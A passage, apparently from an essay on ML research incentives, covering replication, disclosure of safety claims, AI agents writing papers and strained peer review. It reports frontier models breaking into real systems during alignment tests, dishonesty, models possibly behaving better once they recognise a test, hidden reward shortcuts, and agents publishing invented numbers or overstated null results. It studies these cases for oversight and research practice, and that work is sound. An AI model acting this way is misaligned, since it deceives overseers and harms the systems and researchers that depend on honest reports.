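Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but if those runs were independent, a true attack rate of up to 1% would still be consistent with that result. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was taking an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, and may have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this or better training explains the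 improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

Another weakness is that Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results while also being one of the models tested. An independent team should repeat the study with another company's model in those roles, and Paper B could report this replication.

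The institute published the study 12 weeks after the incident. NeurIPS alone would have taken 20 weeks to review it.

### Anthropic's revised account

Anthropic assessed the same incident separately and published its findings on the same day. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. The two teams shared their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts.

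By then Anthropic had changed its mind about a related case. In July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests by a different partner. It called them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. New experiments had shown that clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour, and that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

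Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant ones. After a fourth incident turned up in August, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Conference authors rarely correct a paper this way, and nobody outside Anthropic could have made this correction first, because only Anthropic had the records.

Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A system card based on those audits would therefore have been too reassuring, even if the company had written it honestly. Anthropic has since published the full Mythos 5 transcript from one of these incidents and given METR wide access to investigate for at least eight weeks. It plans to report regularly on model behaviour, separately from its system cards.

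### Mistakes made in training

Some failures happen during training, where outsiders can't see them. For example, engineers might accidentally penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) in its written reasoning. The model might then take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them.

Either way, the model would openly discuss fewer shortcuts, and a developer who relied on its written reasoning would think the penalty had worked. To find out which had happened, the developer would have to check the work itself for shortcuts.

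An account of such a mistake would help every company that monitors its models by reading their reasoning. A university could hardly produce one, since few academics can train models as large as the leading ones.

Companies probably find it hardest to publish failures they have not fixed, which are also the ones outsiders most need to know about. Anthropic's September report is a partial exception, since the company says there that it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

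### What outsiders would need to repeat the tests

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety has an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. A company that says its model is safe enough to release often gives only a summary, while a researcher who reports a score on a standard image test usually releases the code. The table shows some of the paper's examples.

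| Claim | What someone would need to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests on a standard test | The requests, the judge's instructions, the model version, the scoring rules | The requests, the raters' instructions, the reason for the pass mark |
| Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the reward model, the testing software, the original model | The reward model and the testing software |
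| Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The test procedure, the danger threshold and the reasons for it, the scope of the test | The procedure and the reasons for the threshold |

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. One paper that cites the index concludes that third parties could not reproduce the safety claims for Claude Mythos Preview, even though it came with a technical report, a risk report and outside evaluations.

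Under one proposal, NeurIPS would require authors who make safety claims about a model to list each claim, state the exact model version and test conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure. Authors would normally publish everything needed to rerun the test. If that would be dangerous, they could show the material to a confidential panel, which would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If they could not do that either, they could still mention the claim, but not as evidence that a model is safe to release.

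NeurIPS would start by adding five questions to its checklist for authors. A year later it would try the panel, with five to seven academics and staff of government institutes, on at most five papers. In the third year it would add labels showing the level of disclosure and penalties for authors who misuse the levels.

The most obvious objection is security, because a test of whether a model helps people build weapons may itself contain dangerous information. The confidential panel is a reasonable answer, and the October study shows that something like it can work. The institute and Anthropic agreed who could read the full transcripts and who could read redacted ones, and the institute is sharing them with METR. But staff at government institutes and METR have often worked with the companies they would be judging. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the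 authors in the past five years, which could leave very few eligible experts.

Their answer on cost is weaker. They expect the paperwork to take authors several hours and limit the panel's workload, but somebody would still have to pay to rerun the tests. The institute's second experiment took 3,300 long runs on some of the world's most advanced models, including 200 extra runs to study the reasoning of two of them. The proposal would let an outsider repeat it, but would give them no more money or credit for doing so.

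Nobody can repeat a test on a model that the company has switched off, even with every question and scoring rule. The proposal would have authors identify the model version and warn readers if it might change, but this wouldn't stop the company from withdrawing it. A company could keep old models available to the panel for a few years, or researchers could include an open-weight model in each study so that at least part of it stays repeatable.

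The rule's biggest limitation is that companies don't submit system cards to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies do submit their most important technical work there because they want the legitimacy of peer review. That is true of new training methods, but an official deciding about a new model mostly reads the system card, which the rule would not cover. University teams would have to comply, so papers like C would take more work to produce. The rule would help Paper B most, because its authors could get the original test materials without relying on anyone's goodwill.

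### Research that companies hold back

Companies also decide whether their researchers can publish. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said the paper did not meet the company's standard because it ignored too much relevant research. Gebru left Google, and she and the company disagreed over whether she had resigned or been fired. The paper appeared at a conference the next year.

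In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its papers harder to publish, with a six-month delay for "strategic" work on generative AI. A researcher there told the newspaper that the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The researcher said it had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like an attack on a competitor. Google DeepMind said it was updating its policies but would still let its teams publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses and said it publishes them after giving those affected time to respond.

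These accounts come partly from anonymous employees, and outsiders can't check a paper they have never seen. But the reported reasons are believable, because an employer has an interest in how its model compares with others. An embargo would hurt Paper C most, because it goes out of date quickly.

Companies sometimes release a model before its safety report, or without one, under criteria they set themselves. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a report on it about three weeks later, saying in the meantime that the release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

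### Paying outsiders to find problems

Prizes give people outside companies a reason to look for failures. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks were surprising at the time because larger models were better at almost everything. The judges awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each and none of the larger prizes.

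The organisers and winners published the tasks together in TMLR in 2023, as *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better*, so the winners got academic credit as well as money for work that might otherwise have gone unpublished. Researchers at Google soon tested still larger models, and performance kept getting worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks. The failures such tasks reveal can go out of date as quickly as evaluation reports, so someone needs to retest the winning entries.

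Contests that pay people to break a safeguard reward only successful attacks, so participants have little reason to write up failed ones, even though these are evidence that the safeguard works. For the failures to be counted, the company has to publish the number of attempts as well as the successes. Anthropic did this for a public contest in February 2025, in which more than 300 people took part and four got past all eight stages.

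Governments also pay for evaluations. In November 2024, UK AISI offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities, which rewards novelty much as NeurIPS does. It also offered grants of up to £200,000 each for research on AI's wider risks to society, and announced 20 recipients in April 2025. The largest current programme is its Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total and announced its first 60 funded projects in February 2026. If all the money went to those projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each, easily enough for four months' work on a replication.

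A grant pays researchers before they know the result, so a null result is less of a financial risk for them than for someone competing for a prize. But grants last only a few years, and academics who win them still need publications for their next job.

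## AI agents that write papers and rerun experiments

A grant for Paper B mostly pays for months of a researcher's time. AI agents can now do some of that work in days, because they write code, run experiments and draft papers with little supervision. But they speed up work on every kind of paper, including bad ones, and people still have to review the results.

### A machine-written null result

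In 2025 a paper by The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, passed review at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop for negative results. Starting from the workshop's theme, the system proposed a hypothesis, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. It used a tree search for the experiments, trying several versions of a program, fixing or dropping those that crashed, and building on those that worked best.

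Sakana's researchers chose three of the system's papers and submitted them with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that a few submissions might come from AI, but not which. Two of the papers scored too low for acceptance, but the third scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough. It reported that an extra training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways brought no improvement, a null result much like Paper A's. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because the field had not decided whether to publish AI-written papers alongside human ones.

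One acceptance is weak evidence of a system's ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many cheap papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, three submissions would produce at least one acceptance 49% of the time. Sakana, however, disclosed all three of its submissions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, independently tested the system's first version and report that coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments, and that four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

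### Repeating published work

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI agents can replicate machine learning research. An agent gets one of 20 papers from ICML 2024 and has to write the code and run the experiments without seeing the original code. A rubric splits the 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. Machine learning PhD students given 48 hours scored 41% on three of the papers.

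CORE-Bench (2024) tests reproduction, which is easier because the agent starts with the authors' code and data. Its makers declared it solved in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 got about 95% of the hardest tasks right.

PaperBench's first scores are far out of date. Agents in 2026 could run experiments for days at a time, according to *The Life of a Negative Result*, a blog post about 153 attempts by 18 models to train a small language model in fewer steps. The longest attempt lasted 8.7 days, and the best model closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the random noise in their set-up before trusting any result, a step many human authors skip. In 42 of those 62 runs, they found that results varied even with identical random seeds.

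According to the same post, the model Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful change because of a bug it had introduced itself. If it had written this up, the paper would have been one of the misleading null results that Lee worries about.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

To set a harder test than repeating known work, Kirgis and colleagues took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for computing and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

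The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. They then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the failures as findings, although the experiments were too small to support such conclusions. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing the study. Neither spent half of its budget for model use.

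This is a bad sign for Paper A, because an agent that treats any drop in a score as a finding will produce many unreliable null results.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, but stronger models have come out since. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated these papers at about workshop level and low on novelty, though nobody had checked those ratings against human decisions.

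Paper B is probably the best fit for agents, because someone else has already chosen the question and the experiment.

### The growth in submissions

ICLR (2026) received 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, an increase of 68%. Its pool of reviewers grew by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. AAAI's submissions roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 for its 2026 conference, and it tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

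ICLR 2027 is much larger again, though the most quoted figure, 60,000 submissions, is uncertain. Hiemstra (2026) gave that figure on social media in October, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* cites a press report for a similar number. Hiemstra's post included a screenshot of another researcher's claim that submissions for 2027 exceeded those of all earlier years combined. The table in the screenshot is described as ending with 55,972 submissions for 2026. The 2026 conference had only 19,525, so 55,972 may be the count for 2027, or a running total of earlier years, in which case 2027 had more. If the screenshot is right, ICLR 2027 received about 56,000 submissions or more under either reading.

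Far fewer papers reached reviewers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) counts 40,458 reviewed papers for 2027, up 115% from 18,791. The submissions that were not reviewed may include abstracts with no full paper and papers over the new limits, which ICLR said it would reject at random.

Nobody has shown how much of this growth AI caused. ICLR's organisers note that the field was growing quickly before AI could write papers, but also that it is now easy to produce something that only looks like a paper. For 2027, ICLR used a coarser rating scale, and papers seem to have received fewer reviews each. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* simulated the effect of all the changes since 2026 and found that the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points.

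### Detectors, limits and interviews

In 2026, NeurIPS's position paper track, for papers that argue a point of view, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for light editing. To enforce this, NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports what share of the paper looks machine-written. Pangram flagged every passage as machine-written in 28.2% of the 969 submissions.

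The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could get a long passage flagged, so they repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%). For another 123, they asked the authors to prove their case with saved versions from before and after using AI. The shorter passages also made it easier for AI-written papers to avoid detection. Three of ten test papers written by ChatGPT scored below 90%.

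A detector's score is based on wording, so it would flag a sound null result that an AI wrote up from a researcher's notes but miss an invented experiment that a person described in their own words. The rule covered only position papers, but machine-written text is also spreading in the Evaluations and Datasets Track, where the share of sampled papers scoring at least 90% on an AI-text detector rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026.

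TMLR is the journal best suited to Papers A and B. *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers due for rejection without review and invited their authors to a call. One withdrew, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Of the seven who did, three couldn't answer basic questions about their papers and three struggled with technical details. The seventh answered everything, but Shah found a serious error in one of the paper's main claims. TMLR rejected all ten and let only the seventh author resubmit.

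Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on this, or about three hours a paper. At that rate, interviewing authors about every paper that ICLR reviewed for 2027 would take more than 100,000 hours.

TMLR's submissions tripled in a year, and it now rejects about 53% without review, up from 6% in 2023. Since July, a sole author can submit only two papers a year. TMLR also adds an AI review of whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, and in August it began requiring authors to explain their findings clearly.

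ICLR's submission limits affect newcomers most. The conference lets each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for it. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though some of those it accepted were excellent. The largest preprint server, arXiv, has also decided to cap how many papers each person can submit (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*).

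Some reviewers also use AI, even when it is banned. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy of limited use. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model.

*ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (机器之心, 2026) reports complaints about the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027. One researcher observes that a language model can list a hundred limitations of any paper but can't tell which matter. This would hurt null results and replications, because they always have limitations and seldom have a record score to outweigh them.

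### Failures that machines can read

Lee thinks that language models have made null results worth publishing. Leaving them unpublished used to make sense because finding a relevant one among thousands of papers took longer than trying the idea again. A language model can search those papers in seconds, which removes the main reason not to publish null results.

Lee adds that models learn from published research, in which most experiments succeed, and may therefore be too optimistic about new ideas. There is some evidence that training on failures helps, since researchers improved a language model's predictions by training it on failed chemical reactions as well as successful ones. Agents also use their own failures. *The Life of a Negative Result* describes a mathematics project in which all 650 of the first round's conjectures failed. The system recorded why 106 of them failed and what would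 justify another attempt, and read this record before starting the second round.

Lee has not tested the main claim but proposes a test. Models would predict the outcomes of several hundred completed clinical trials, with and without records of related failures, and with and without notes on why each trial failed. If unsorted failures made the predictions worse, publishing everything would be a mistake. Lee warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them.

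In the earlier example of 100 safety methods, suppose agents run the tests, and bugs in a quarter of the experiments make a method look useless whether or not it works. Only 6 of the 10 working methods now pass, while about 87 of the 90 useless ones fail. A published list of failures would be right about 96% of the time, but it would include 4 of the 10 working methods. Anyone who used the list to decide what not to try would miss those 4. Lee's notes on causes are therefore essential, and someone has to check them.

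### Papers written to please reviewers

Liu and colleagues fear that cheap papers and superficial reviews will encourage each other. Their model has two groups. Authors either write mainly to get accepted or explore questions whose answers may not impress anyone. Reviewers either check the work carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of superficial reviews. The extra payoffs are

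for an author who writes for acceptance: α + βy,

for a reviewer who is superficial: γ + κx.

If β is positive, authors gain more from writing for acceptance when reviewing is superficial. If κ is positive, more papers written for acceptance mean more work for reviewers, who then gain more from reviewing superficially. Authors and reviewers both gradually shift towards whichever strategy currently benefits them more.

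Suppose α and γ are −1, β and κ are 2, and authors and reviewers adapt equally fast. Authors then benefit from writing for acceptance when more than half of reviews are superficial, and reviewers benefit from reviewing superficially when more than half of authors write for acceptance. Both shares fall to zero if they start at 40% and rise to 100% if they start at 60%, whether or not anyone wants that outcome.

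AI changes α, which includes the difference in resources the two kinds of research require. If easier writing raises α from −1 to −0.4, writing for acceptance becomes the better strategy once 20% of reviews are superficial. The field that started with 40% superficial reviews then ends up in the bad state too, although its reviewers' incentives haven't changed.

Liu and colleagues chose their own illustrative numbers and do not claim to forecast what any conference will do. Some parts of what they describe do exist, though. In one study they cite, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers reporting experiments that were never run. In another, an auditor who saw only the manuscript was right about flaws 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for one who also had records of how the system did the work.

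In the model, more audits and better rewards for reviewers could reverse the cycle, and temporary help might be enough if it moved the field past the tipping point. The Alignment Journal has taken a small step toward better rewards by paying its reviewers.

Lee disagrees with Liu and colleagues less than it seems. Lee is right that failures have gained readers, but those readers need someone to separate real null results from broken experiments, and superficial reviewers would not do that.

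### Labour or reviewer attention

For experiments the size of Paper B, reviewer attention now looks scarcer than labour. Suppose agents cut the time for Paper B from four months to one, but the time for a new method only from six months to four, because more of the work on a new method is deciding what to try. Even with sceptical main-track reviewers, Paper B would then earn 27 points a month and the new method 14.5. Before agents, Paper B earned 6.8 and the new method 9.6.

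Limits on submissions undo this advantage. A student who can send only one paper to ICLR has no reason to consider points per month, only the chance that the paper gets in, which in the earlier example was 25% for the new method and 10% for Paper B. Someone working alone who used agents to replicate 20 safety findings could send TMLR only two papers a year. Putting all 20 into one paper, as Raff did with his 255 replications, would make more sense, but reviewers would then have 20 experiments to check.

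Labour and money still limit replications that involve training a large model, and no agent can retest a model that a company has withdrawn. Paper C depends least on reviewers. An agent can run its tests soon after a model's release, but an official still has to decide whether to trust the results.

Some uses of agents could save reviewers time. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge already welcomes AI-assisted studies, and a conference could have an agent rerun each paper's code before a reviewer opened it. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* suggests an optional AI check that returns papers that aren't ready. It also suggests that each submission name one of its authors as a reader, so that the number of readers grows with the number of papers. Rerunning the code would catch numbers that don't match the paper, but not badly tuned baselines like those Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues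 found.
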